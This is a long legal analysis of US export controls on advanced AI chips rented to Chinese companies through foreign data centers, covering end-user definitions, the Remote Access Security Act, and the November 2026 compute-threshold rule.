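The first premise fits the word "ultimately" and the purpose of the controls. BIS restricts chips because of the models that people can train on them, and the operator in Johor usually neither chooses the model nor keeps a copy. But this test of use is too broad as it stands. Someone who types a question into a chatbot also decides, in a small way, what a chip computes and gets the result. If that makes a person the end user, one chip can have a million end users in a day, too many for an exporter to name.

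The claim that the tenant makes the decisions and gets the result is true of a company that rents machines and runs its own software. It is less true of a company that hires a cloud provider to train a model to its specifications, because the provider then makes many of the decisions.

The third premise is the weakest. Section 748.5 refers to receiving the "exported or reexported items", and the exported item is the chip, while access is a service that the chip makes possible. Treating every tenant as the end user would also produce an odd result. The definition requires a person abroad, so if a Texas company with no foreign staff rented the whole Johor cluster, the chips would have no end user.

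In an ordinary rental, the operator fits the text of the end-user definition better than the tenant does, although treating the tenant as the end user would better serve the purpose of the rules. A chip could have two end users, but the tenant would still have to "receive" it somehow. Long exclusive leases are the borderline cases because the tenant can plausibly meet both parts of the definition, receiving the chip and using it.

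### How BIS has described tenants

BIS has not used the terms consistently. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it said that the party owning the "advanced compute" should apply for validated end-user status. It recognized that five different parties might be involved: the owner of the data center, the provider of its physical security, the owner of the chips, the provider of "logical security" (the protection of software and accounts), and the party with access to the computing.

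In the Johor arrangement, DayOne might own and guard the building, Oracle might own the servers and control the accounts, and ByteDance might have access to the computing. Oracle would then have applied, and the status would have made it the "end user" in name. BIS could require Oracle to obtain written assurances from DayOne and ByteDance. This only modestly supports the operator's claim, since an agency may pick the chip owner as applicant simply because the owner is easiest to inspect.

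However, BIS worded other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule as if rental were a kind of transfer. For certain transactions, according to JD Supra, the ultimate consignee had to certify that it would make no transfers outside a group of favored countries, "including through" Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) access, which is the rental of basic computing on which customers run their own software. But a certification can forbid more than the general law does, and BIS may have mentioned cloud access because companies would not otherwise have thought of it as a transfer.

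The clearest evidence that the tenant is the end user comes from January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its review of certain chip sales to China. Applicants had to list "remote end users" that were located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. The ultimate consignee had to screen customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS applied the term "end user" to those who log in and distinguished them from the company that receives the chips. But it did so in the conditions for one kind of license and did not change the definition in section 748.5.

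### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS first addressed the question in January 2009, in an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing. Advisory opinions answer a company's question about particular facts. This one concluded that supplying computational capacity was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If an engineer abroad rented processors, ran a simulation and downloaded a controlled design, BIS said the company supplying the processors would not be the exporter of that design.

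The 2014 opinion dealt with a slightly different service, a "cloud-based storefront" where customers used software on the provider's servers. BIS concluded that the provider did not export the software as long as customers could not download it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the hosted software business grow quickly, because providers did not have to treat every customer's login as a possible export. Wiley describes the opinion as reaffirming the 2009 position, which it did for hosted software, but BIS reached no new conclusion about customers who rent thousands of bare processors.

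Latham & Watkins points out that the opinions depend on their facts, mainly address the duties of cloud providers, and do not cover every form of cloud computing. In 2009, BIS was also not yet thinking about the danger that prompted the 2022 chip controls. Still, companies had good reason to rely on the opinions, because BIS let them stand for years while the cloud industry built data centers around the world.

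The opinions also leave a gap that BIS later used, because they address only what happens once the servers are running. The earlier shipment from Taiwan to Johor is a reexport, and the opinions don't prevent BIS from requiring a license for it based on how the operator plans to use the servers. An operator could therefore rent out computing without exporting anything, while its supplier violated the EAR by shipping the chips.

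### The 2025 statement on training models

BIS began to use this gap on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS presented its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as an update to earlier advisory opinions. It had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries.

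One of its examples closely resembles the Johor arrangement. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a supplier may need a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign IaaS provider if it knows both that the provider will use them to train models for parties headquartered in certain countries and that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

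This second condition keeps the statement from being a general ban. A supplier would need a license if it knew an operator would train a weapons-design model for a Chinese military institute, but this policy would not require one merely because ByteDance planned to train a video recommendation model. A general-purpose language model falls in between, since engineers could use it to write advertisements or analyze intercepted messages. Even under BIS's broad definition of knowledge, the possibility of military use is not enough. If it were, nearly every large training run would meet the condition, and BIS would have had no reason to mention knowledge of a particular use.

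The statement's wording gives the operator's claim some support, because the IaaS provider is the party that "will use" the chips. But BIS guidance issued the same day gave companies reason to be more careful. It listed as a warning sign a cloud customer that could not affirm that its own users were headquartered outside China, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Nine months later, the firm still saw no comprehensive embargo on Chinese access to data centers. It advised operators that they could serve such customers but should do so carefully.

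### From buying a rack to calling a model

It is hard to say where use begins. For example, a hypothetical company in Shenzhen needs a thousand H100s for six months, or about 4.4 million chip-hours, to train a model. It could get them in several ways, and its engineers' work would be much the same in all but the last.

| Arrangement | What the Shenzhen company controls | What a rule starting here would add |
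|---|---|---|
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys the racks | The chips, including their location and resale | Purchases by Chinese groups abroad |
| It leases a cluster built to order | The design of the cluster and most of its useful life | Large clusters that an operator buys for one known tenant |
| It rents dedicated servers | Whole machines for a fixed period | Anyone who takes a whole machine, even for a day |
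| It rents shared virtual machines | Its own software and data on part of a machine | Almost all other customers for rented AI computing |
| It calls a hosted model | Its requests to a model that someone else runs | Companies that merely use a chatbot or translation service |

If the subsidiary buys the racks, it is clearly the end user, because it receives and uses the chips. The headquarters control has covered such purchases since 2023. A rule that covered only purchases would be easy to apply, but the Shenzhen group could avoid it by signing a lease.

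Now suppose an operator agrees to buy the same racks, arrange them as the Shenzhen company asks, and lease them to it for five years. The tenant has exclusive use of the chips for most of their commercial life, which gives it much of the benefit of owning them. Accountants treat a lease as similar to a sale when it transfers nearly all the risks and rewards of an asset. An export rule could use similar criteria, such as who chose the equipment, who loses money if it stands idle, and who can sell it when the lease ends. The parties settle these terms before the servers ship, so the exporter could in principle find them out.

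With dedicated servers, the shipment is not tied to a particular tenant. In this case, the operator bought 125 eight-chip servers a year ago for whoever might want them, and the Shenzhen company rents them all for six months. During the contract, the company controls the machines as fully as in the lease, but nobody knew it would be the tenant when the servers left Taiwan. A license requirement based only on what the exporter knew at shipment would not cover the rental. To cover it, BIS has to treat the later contract as a regulated event.

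Virtual machines make it hard even to identify the chip. Software can divide a server among several customers, and may run a customer's program on different machines from day to day. The Shenzhen company can use 4.4 million chip-hours over the six months, but may not be able to name any chip it used the whole time. The definition of an end user assumes that somebody receives a particular item, so it fits this arrangement badly, and a count of total computing would fit better.

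In the last step, the Shenzhen company uses a hosted model, which the operator or another developer has already trained and runs on its own chips. The company sends text and gets text back. It can't train a new model from scratch this way, and its requests may share a chip with those of hundreds of other customers. The 2014 opinion on hosted software fits this arrangement best. A service that lets customers retrain a hosted model on their own data would fall between this and renting a virtual machine.

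The strongest test of whether a tenant uses a chip is whether it can choose the program the chip runs. This test covers leased clusters, dedicated servers and virtual machines, but not ordinary calls to a model. It fits the concern about training, but it would also cover many harmless customers, such as a Chinese university renting one chip for a biology project, so a rule based on it needs a minimum size or some test of purpose. A rule that covered only dedicated machines would affect fewer customers, but an operator could easily avoid it by dividing the same cluster with software.

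In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose none of these points and instead wrote an end-use control that depends on whether a data center will provide "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power to or for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. For a new shipment, an exporter therefore has to know what Oracle will do with the chips and how much computing the covered customers will get, but doesn't have to decide whether ByteDance is the end user.

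### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud, made before the November rule, shows how closely a rental can resemble a purchase. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, ByteDance would use about 36,000 Blackwell chips through Aolani. The chips would fill about 500 racks in Malaysia and cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing hardware was worth about $100 million.

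At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the racks would total about 1.3 billion TPP, well above the AI Diffusion Rule's national limit of 790 million for ordinary buyers in Malaysia. NVIDIA defended the arrangement by saying that export rules by design allow companies to build and operate clouds outside the controlled countries.

NVIDIA was right about the general rule at the time. If Aolani had no Chinese parent, bought the servers and ran them, it was the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and, on the better reading, the end user. NVIDIA's phrase "by design" is more doubtful. BIS's worries about rented computing in 2023 suggest that it knew about the gap and tolerated it, rather than creating it on purpose. The later AI Diffusion Rule deliberately allowed for foreign clouds, but within limits that this project could have exceeded.

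The size of the purchase makes it harder to treat Aolani as independent. An operator with $100 million of hardware cannot ordinarily add 25 times as much without outside money, and lenders would want to know who was going to pay for the computing. A long contract with ByteDance would be the obvious security for a loan. Borrowing against contracts with future customers is also normal for builders of power plants and office towers, and it doesn't make the customer the owner.

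The word "for" in the headquarters control can cover more than the party named on the delivery papers. Whether it covers this purchase would depend on contract terms that are not public, but that a careful supplier would have wanted to read before shipping. If Aolani bears the loss when ByteDance leaves, and can then rent the racks to someone else, the racks are Aolani's business assets. If ByteDance financed the racks, chose them, had sole use of them and could take them over at the end of the contract, Aolani would look more like a company that holds the chips on ByteDance's behalf.

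Since November 19, the parties have had less room to argue about who the end user is. Unless Aolani has an American headquarters or parent, any racks not shipped by then need a license because they are going to Malaysia. A supplier that knows ByteDance will rent them also has to consider the control on remote access, because the planned cluster has more than a hundred times the computing power that triggers it.

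### The engineers who flew to Malaysia

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a smaller case, in which a Chinese AI company had rented about 300 servers with NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data center. That March, four of the company's engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training a model. They loaded the data at the data center and planned to take the trained model home.

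Their trip does not make the employer more likely to count as the end user, because a customer who uses a rented server on site possesses it no more than one who logs in from Beijing. Unless the employer had taken over the machines more fully, the operator was still the party that had received them. If the operator also had no Chinese parent, and the supplier did not know of a military-intelligence or weapons use, the arrangement was probably lawful under the chip controls of the time.

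The engineers showed that a network connection matters little here. Large data sets can take a long time to send over the internet, so it makes sense to carry them on drives. The finished model is much smaller and can be carried home on a few of the same drives. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model), but never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that classification. BIS is therefore trying to control the computing before training starts rather than the file that training produces.

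If each of the 300 servers held eight H100s, the cluster had an aggregate TPP of about 38 million. Today, a supplier that knew of a plan to rent such a cluster to a Chinese company would need a license even if every engineer worked on site, because the new control depends on access to computing power, not the user's location.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of Americans. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, would amend that law so that BIS could also require a license for remote access itself.

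The bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person through a network connection "from a location other than where the item is physically located". The access can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, but it counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill leaves BIS to decide later which items and customers need a license. Latham & Watkins notes that this authority would extend well beyond AI chips, although BIS could choose to use only a small part of it.

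With this authority, BIS would no longer need to establish who receives a rented chip. If the company in Shenzhen logged in to the data center in Johor, BIS could regulate the login whether the operator or the tenant is the end user. The definition might still not cover the four engineers while they worked at the data center, since they would be in the same place as the chips. If they connected from a hotel in Kuala Lumpur, whether the definition covered them would depend on whether "location" means the building or the country.

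The bill would also reach chips inside the United States. When an American operator buys servers in Texas and installs them in Virginia, it exports nothing, and renting them to a Chinese company does not export the chips either. The November 2026 rule largely does not cover this rental, because its license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. A rule that stops ByteDance from renting in Malaysia but lets it rent in Virginia is easier to defend on the ground that American authorities can inspect and shut down a data center in Virginia than as a limit on what the company can compute.

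An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill that names some dangers more specifically, including models that could help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In March 2026 the legislation was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee, and no Senate vote has been reported since.

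In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. They argued that existing controls restricted chip sales but did not adequately address rentals, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Moolenaar had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed, but he evidently did not think that was enough.

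#### Whether BIS needed the new law

McCormick said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone used advanced chips remotely to train a model. Eleven months after he introduced his bill, BIS imposed a license requirement aimed at that activity. For new chips, BIS required a license for the shipment to the data center, which the 2018 statute already allows it to control. It did not require a license for each login, so the requirement conflicts less with McCormick's statement than it may seem to.

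Chips that are already installed are harder for BIS to control. The November rule also applies when a data center changes from a permitted use to supplying large amounts of computing power to covered Chinese customers. Because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, BIS can say that the new contract is a transfer, even though no server moves. An operator could reply that its end use is still selling cloud computing and that only its customers have changed, which again raises the question of who uses a rented chip.

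BIS can partly answer that end-use controls often depend on whom an activity serves. Making parts for a civilian airline, for example, is a different end use from making the same parts for an air force. But the Remote Access Security Act would remove the doubt about BIS's power, and operators that dislike the November rule can cite the bill as evidence that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. This evidence is limited because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

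### The dispute over earlier deployments

The November rule sets new requirements and also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". They matter to Oracle, Aolani and their suppliers because a clearer rule from BIS doesn't erase an earlier violation. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bans knowingly using, servicing, selling or financing unlawfully exported items. If a shipment in 2024 was unlawful, the ban could apply to the technician who repairs the servers today and the bank that lent money against them.

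Before November 2026, an ordinary commercial rental to a Chinese company could have made the operator's chips unlawful in only a few ways.

| Possible ground | When it would have applied |
|---|---|
| Headquarters control | The exporter knew that the chips were "for" a company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China |
| Controls on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction | The exporter knew of such a use |
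| Entity List | A listed company had one of the roles in section 748.5, which for a tenant would usually mean end user |

The military and weapons controls were clearly in force, and BIS had warned cloud suppliers about them in 2025. They can make particular deployments unlawful, but they cannot support a general claim that renting to Chinese companies is unlawful. The Entity List argument applies only if the tenant is listed and counts as an end user, and the second point is disputed. The general claim would therefore have to depend mostly on the headquarters control and the word "for".

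That reading has some support. "For" is broader than "to", and a supplier that knew ByteDance would use every server in an order for the server's whole working life could hardly say that ByteDance had nothing to do with the purchase. The Bureau of Industry and Security also calls the new control an extension of this one, which at least suggests that it sees the two as closely related.

The new control in the November rule makes the broad reading hard to accept. The headquarters control has no minimum amount of computing, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to the most powerful chips. The new control applies only above a computing threshold, exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of social media companies, and allows case-by-case review. If the headquarters control had already covered every chip that an operator bought for a Chinese tenant, the new control would have added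 little for those chips beyond an easier standard of review. BIS presented it as a new restriction, which makes sense only if the headquarters control had not already covered many of these shipments.

Statements by officials and lawyers at the time also suggest that remote access was generally legal before the new rule. Wiley states that U.S. export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access to places that could not receive the chips themselves. In March 2026, Latham & Watkins wrote that countries of concern were generally not prevented from using chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the new rule was "further aligning" protections on remote access with the controls on shipments, which implies that they had not fully matched. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*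 (2026), the committee's chairman, Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". "Loophole" is a political word, not a legal finding, but people seldom use it for conduct that was already illegal.

The treatment of existing suppliers also fits the view that most of them had acted lawfully. Those that continue without obtaining a license within 90 days of November 19 may "face future export restrictions". That is a surprisingly mild response if they are using unlawfully exported chips, although BIS might have given even violators time to comply, as it did in its May 2026 guidance when it let "bona fide operators" keep using chips they held. The mild threat may also reflect BIS's weak authority over installed servers, since an operator that keeps serving the same tenant has changed neither its end use nor its end user.

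The evidence is strongly against treating all earlier rentals to Chinese companies as violations. A project is more exposed if the supplier knew that the operator was buying a cluster for a single Chinese tenant, because the word "for" applies most clearly there. An operator that bought servers for general use and later rented some of them to ByteDance is in a much better position. Even in the exposed cases, BIS would have to explain why companies should have understood the headquarters control to cover them when its 2009 opinion appeared to leave cloud computing unrestricted.

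The dispute complicates operators' choices. An operator that applies for a license within the 90 days must tell BIS about its Chinese tenants, which may give the agency evidence about earlier shipments. Asking BIS in a public comment to withdraw the assertions may also draw attention to an operator's past conduct. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider raising concerns through trade associations or other intermediaries, which would let an operator contest BIS's account without discussing its own customers.

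## Rules keyed to the amount of computing supplied

Section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added in the November 2026 rule, requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In Johor, those are mostly Chinese companies. BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, roughly the combined TPP of 758 H100s. An operator that stays below it can generally rent chips to a Chinese company as before. Wiley therefore concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

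### What triggers the license requirement

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes findings by the research firm of that name, says the rule treats remote access as an export. This is close to the rule's practical effect, but the license is still for the chip rather than for remote access to it.

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. BIS left out 3A090.c, the entry for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory next to the processor in an AI chip, so a shipment of that memory alone does not need a license under this section.

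The license requirement applies only if the party making the shipment has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the item will go into such a data center. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan ships to a Johor operator that has only Malaysian customers and no plans for others. The server maker needs no license under section 744.24, even if the operator signs a large Chinese tenant a year later. But BIS defines knowledge broadly, so the server maker cannot protect itself by not asking about the operator's customers.

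The data center's service can give "direct or indirect access", and the computing can go "to or for" a Chinese company. This wording covers a tenant that rents through a go-between. It also seems to cover a Singapore contractor that rents chips in its own name to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, even if the client never logs in.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the control applies to items destined for a data center that will provide this access, even if those items will not serve the Chinese customer. Suppose a data center in Johor supplies 1,000 H100s to ByteDance, and the operator orders 80 more for a Malaysian hospital. Read literally, the section requires a license for the hospital's chips too, because they are going to the same data center. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from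 the rest, which would limit this problem.

The requirement also applies when an installed server later starts supplying Chinese companies with computing above the threshold, even if the company that now holds the server had no part in the original export.

The EAR usually exempts foreign-made products if American parts make up no more than 25 percent of their value, but Section 744.24 has no such exemption. Suppose a French company sells a data center in Johor a $20 million computing system containing $4 million of American chips. American parts make up 20 percent of the value, so the seller could ordinarily rely on the exemption. It cannot do so if it knows that the data center will supply Chinese companies with computing above the threshold, because the control still applies to the American chips inside the system.

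BIS reviews applications under the section case by case, which leaves it a lot of discretion. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial it set in 2023 for top-category chips that a Chinese group wanted to buy abroad. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, think U.S. policy will more likely take a middle path than commit fully to either deal-making with China or robust enforcement. BIS could follow any of these courses without changing the rule, by granting more or fewer licenses.

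### The threshold in chips

The section applies only when access exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. For the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore supply 757 H100s and stay just below the threshold, while the 758th brings the total to 12,000,656. Operators usually install these chips in servers of eight, so the 95th full server would cross the threshold.

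| Chip | Dense peak that gives the highest TPP (teraFLOPS) | TPP | Most chips without exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 at 8 bits | about 20,900 | 573 |
| NVIDIA B200, in eight-chip servers | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 333 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, in GB200 racks | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra, in GB300 racks | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

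The dense peak speeds come from the makers' published specifications, which round them, so an operator would be unwise to plan to install exactly the maximum number of chips. The first Blackwell versions reach the threshold at 300 to 333 chips. Blackwell Ultra, a later version, reaches it at 200 because NVIDIA raised its speed at 4 bits and the highest TPP applies. Each GB200 rack holds 72 chips, so four racks stay below the threshold and five exceed it.

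The threshold is equivalent to about one megawatt of power, the data center industry's usual measure of capacity. NVIDIA lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its own eight-chip H100 server, so 95 servers would need up to about 970 kilowatts, not counting cooling. That is a small fraction of a medium-size data center's capacity.

ByteDance planned to use a cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips through Aolani Cloud, with about 72 chips per rack, which matches the GB200 design. At 40,000 TPP per chip, the cluster would total 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold. Using the B200 figure, it would be 108 times the threshold. Tencent's canceled contract with Oracle was for 100,000 chips, which would have been 300 times the threshold if they were B200s. The section also covers much smaller projects. The 300 rented servers that four Chinese engineers visited in Malaysia in 2025 would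 be about three times the threshold if each held eight H100s.

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, had a higher limit than the new threshold. However, it counted deliveries per calendar year, so a buyer could use it again the next year and build up a larger cluster. The new threshold counts the computing that Chinese customers can access, so it does not reset each year.

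The threshold does not account for how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a four-hour test exceeds it while using 4,000 chip-hours, but one that rents 757 for a year can use about 6.6 million chip-hours without exceeding it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with the same peak speed at 8 and 16 bits. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but a company could train a model of that size on 757 H100s in about five months without exceeding the threshold.

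### Linked data centers and several tenants

The section applies the threshold to the total computing at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese tenant rents 500 H100s in each of two data centers in Johor, each group has an aggregate TPP of about 7.9 million. Neither group exceeds the threshold if the sites are independent, but if they are linked, the combined total of about 15.8 million does.

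This definition could cover many ordinary cloud regions, since a cloud company often connects several buildings so that customers can use them as one. Two distant regions that only exchange backup copies fit less well because they do not balance workloads. Two sites with different operators are harder to classify if a tenant connects them over the internet with its own software. The tenant can then use them as one system, but the operators might not know about the connection.

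Another uncertainty is whether to combine the computing supplied to unrelated Chinese tenants. If three companies with no common owner each rent 300 H100s in the same data center, each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have about 14.2 million. BIS's explanation of the rule supports both answers. In one passage BIS refers to access for "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Elsewhere it refers to data centers that supply significant volumes "to companies" headquartered in the listed places, which suggests a combined total.

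Combining all customers' computing is the somewhat better reading of the text, because BIS uses the threshold to describe the data center's service, not one customer's account. But counting each customer separately fits the purpose better, since three unrelated companies are unlikely to train one large model together. Morrison Foerster lists how to add up computing for the threshold as a key issue for public comment. Until BIS settles it, a careful operator will add up the computing it supplies to all its Chinese tenants.

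Even if BIS counts unrelated companies separately, it can argue that companies in the same group should be counted together. If three ByteDance subsidiaries each rent 300 H100s, on that reading all 900 chips provide computing "for" ByteDance.

### The exemption for commercial recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the license requirement. These systems predict which items a person will want and rank them. An online shop uses one to suggest products, and TikTok uses one to choose the next video based on what a user has watched, liked or skipped. BIS gives the systems of online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says that these functions do not pose the same national security threat.

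The reason for exempting recommendation systems is partly convincing. Ranking videos does not help anyone design a weapon, and a model trained only on clicks cannot write malware. But BIS lists disinformation among the dangers that justify the rule, and a recommender determines what millions of people see. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban, partly because lawmakers feared that Beijing could influence its recommendations. The exemption makes more sense if BIS is concerned with what a large amount of computing makes possible, because someone who controls a popular video feed can misuse it without a large new cluster.

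BIS describes a type of system, but the same H100 can rank videos or train a language model. The two kinds of work used to differ more, because older recommenders relied on huge tables of numbers representing users and items, which needed a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a 2024 paper by Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta, describes recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion parameters, built with methods closely related to those of language models. The largest training runs approached the scale of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. An operator that sees only electricity use and network traffic would probably struggle to tell such a run from chatbot training.

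ByteDance is the hardest customer to classify because it both runs TikTok's recommender and develops general-purpose language models. Suppose it rents 2,000 H100s in one Johor data center and uses 1,400 for recommendations and 600 for language models. If the recommendation chips are exempt and do not count toward the threshold, the other 600 come to about 9.5 million TPP and need no license. If ByteDance then switches 200 chips from recommendations to language models, the total rises to about 12.7 million. It can do this without moving any servers, and the contract may stay the same. The recommender also serves fewer users at night, so ByteDance would have a good commercial reason to use the idle chips for training.

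Some work serves both purposes. ByteDance could train a model to describe videos, then use the descriptions to improve recommendations and the model itself in a chatbot. A broad reading of the exemption would cover this training because it improves a recommender, while a narrow reading would cover only the system that ranks the videos. The narrow reading fits BIS's reason better, because a model that can describe videos can also help analyze surveillance footage.

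An operator can confine chips to recommendations if it keeps control of the software. It could set aside a cluster that shares no network or storage with other AI work and run only programs it has approved. ByteDance would lose much of the flexibility it pays for and might have to show Oracle code it regards as a trade secret. A promise in the contract would be cheaper, but on a shared cluster it would depend almost entirely on ByteDance's honesty unless the operator could check what the chips were doing.

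### Oracle's service in Johor

Section 744.24 applies to Oracle even though the company is headquartered in the United States. BIS excludes American companies only from the five-country requirement, and it applies the data center control to sites "wherever located". If a server maker in Taiwan sends Oracle a thousand H100s for a Malaysian bank, at a site with no large Chinese tenants, the shipment needs a report but no license. If Oracle has ordered the same servers for ByteDance's language models, the server maker needs a license.

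For Oracle, the person responsible and the deadline depend on when the servers arrived and what they do.

| Oracle's servers | License needed | Who must obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| New servers for a data center that will supply ByteDance above the threshold | Before shipment | The exporter or reexporter, which is the server maker in Taiwan, or Oracle if it ships from Texas |
| Installed servers that Oracle later switches to this service | Before the change | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer, here most likely Oracle |
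| Installed servers at a data center that already provided this service before the rule | By February 17, 2027, to continue | The data center, in practice Oracle |

The 30-day grace period allows qualifying servers already in transit to arrive, but it does not authorize years of service to ByteDance. AIAIAI.FYI lists the last day of the grace period as December 21, 2026, probably because the thirtieth day falls on a Saturday.

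The rule's reference to a data center's "owner" could worry DayOne, which often owns the building but not the servers. DayOne cannot assign Oracle's chips to a tenant and may not know who uses them. BIS ends the same list with any "other party making the transfer", which suggests that the duty belongs to whoever changes the use. On that reading, Oracle has the duty in a building it leases, but DayOne would have it if DayOne owned the machines and decided which customers received them.

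Existing suppliers can continue their service during the 90-day period while they apply for a license, but they probably cannot expand it. If Oracle moved installed chips from another customer to ByteDance in December, BIS could treat the move as a new change in use that needed a license first. A smaller operator that supplied ByteDance with 600 H100s before November 19 and added 200 in January would exceed the threshold for the first time. It could not use the 90-day period because it was not supplying a significant amount before the rule.

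AIAIAI.FYI describes the February deadline as a choice between getting a license and cutting off access, although BIS threatens only future export restrictions. That threat is still serious for Oracle, which needs a steady supply of chips for customers worldwide, but it would matter less to a company that planned to leave the cloud business.

Oracle would have to withdraw nearly all the chips it provides to ByteDance to get below the threshold. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the largest cluster the two companies shared would soon need hundreds of times as much power as the threshold allows, so this would be true even if the estimate was several times too high. Oracle's realistic choices are to obtain a license, limit the service to recommendations or find other tenants. If it obtains a license for part of the service, it would still have reason to put ByteDance in a separate data center,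 so that new servers for Malaysian customers would not need licenses too.

### A reseller, a hosted model and a data center in Virginia

Suppose Oracle rents 2,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller, and the reseller rents half of them to a startup in Hangzhou. The startup has indirect access to about 15.8 million TPP. A server maker that knows of this plan before it ships the servers needs a license. If the reseller signs the startup after the servers ship, the operator may need a license instead, but the reseller may be the only one that knows about the deal.

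BIS could argue that the reseller is a "party making the transfer" because its decision changed the use. The reseller could answer that it neither owns nor controls the servers. Oracle can reduce the uncertainty by requiring the reseller to get Oracle's consent before renting chips to a covered company. Oracle should also count all rentals in the data center together, since the same Chinese company could rent 400 H100s from each of two resellers and exceed the threshold without either reseller knowing.

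The section less clearly applies when a Chinese company calls a hosted model, because the company cannot choose the program that the chips run. BIS refers to access to "computing power", which an ordinary chatbot user does not seem to have. "Indirect access" could still cover a customer so large that an operator reserves hundreds of chips for its requests, especially if the customer chooses the model and its settings.

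Few customers would need more than 12 million TPP. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that all its chat and developer services had run on an average of about 227 eight-chip H800 servers over one day. Those servers have a combined TPP of about 28.7 million. A customer calling a hosted model of similar efficiency would have needed about 40 percent as much computing as all of DeepSeek's services to exceed the threshold. Newer models may use more computing for each answer, but most Chinese businesses that call a foreign model would remain far below the threshold.

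The section covers Chinese developers that run their own models on rented chips as well as those that train them, because BIS says it wants to limit computing for the "training or running" of advanced models. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese developers may train at home and run their finished models overseas. Their foreign operators would still need licenses for large deployments, unless the systems qualified as recommenders.

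The section mostly does not cover a Chinese tenant of a data center in Virginia, because nobody exports the chips. The requirement is therefore narrower than Stan's description, "any data centre, anywhere", and the similar phrase "wherever located" used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The narrower reach fits the BIS press release, which mentions only data centers "in third countries".

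Chips at American sites could still affect whether a foreign shipment needs a license if the American and foreign sites are linked. Suppose Oracle supplies a Chinese company with 500 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Johor and runs the two sites as one system. BIS could argue that both sites count toward the threshold and that a new shipment to Johor would therefore need a license. But it could not use section 744.24 to require a license for the servers in Virginia.

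### Why BIS did not restrict all service

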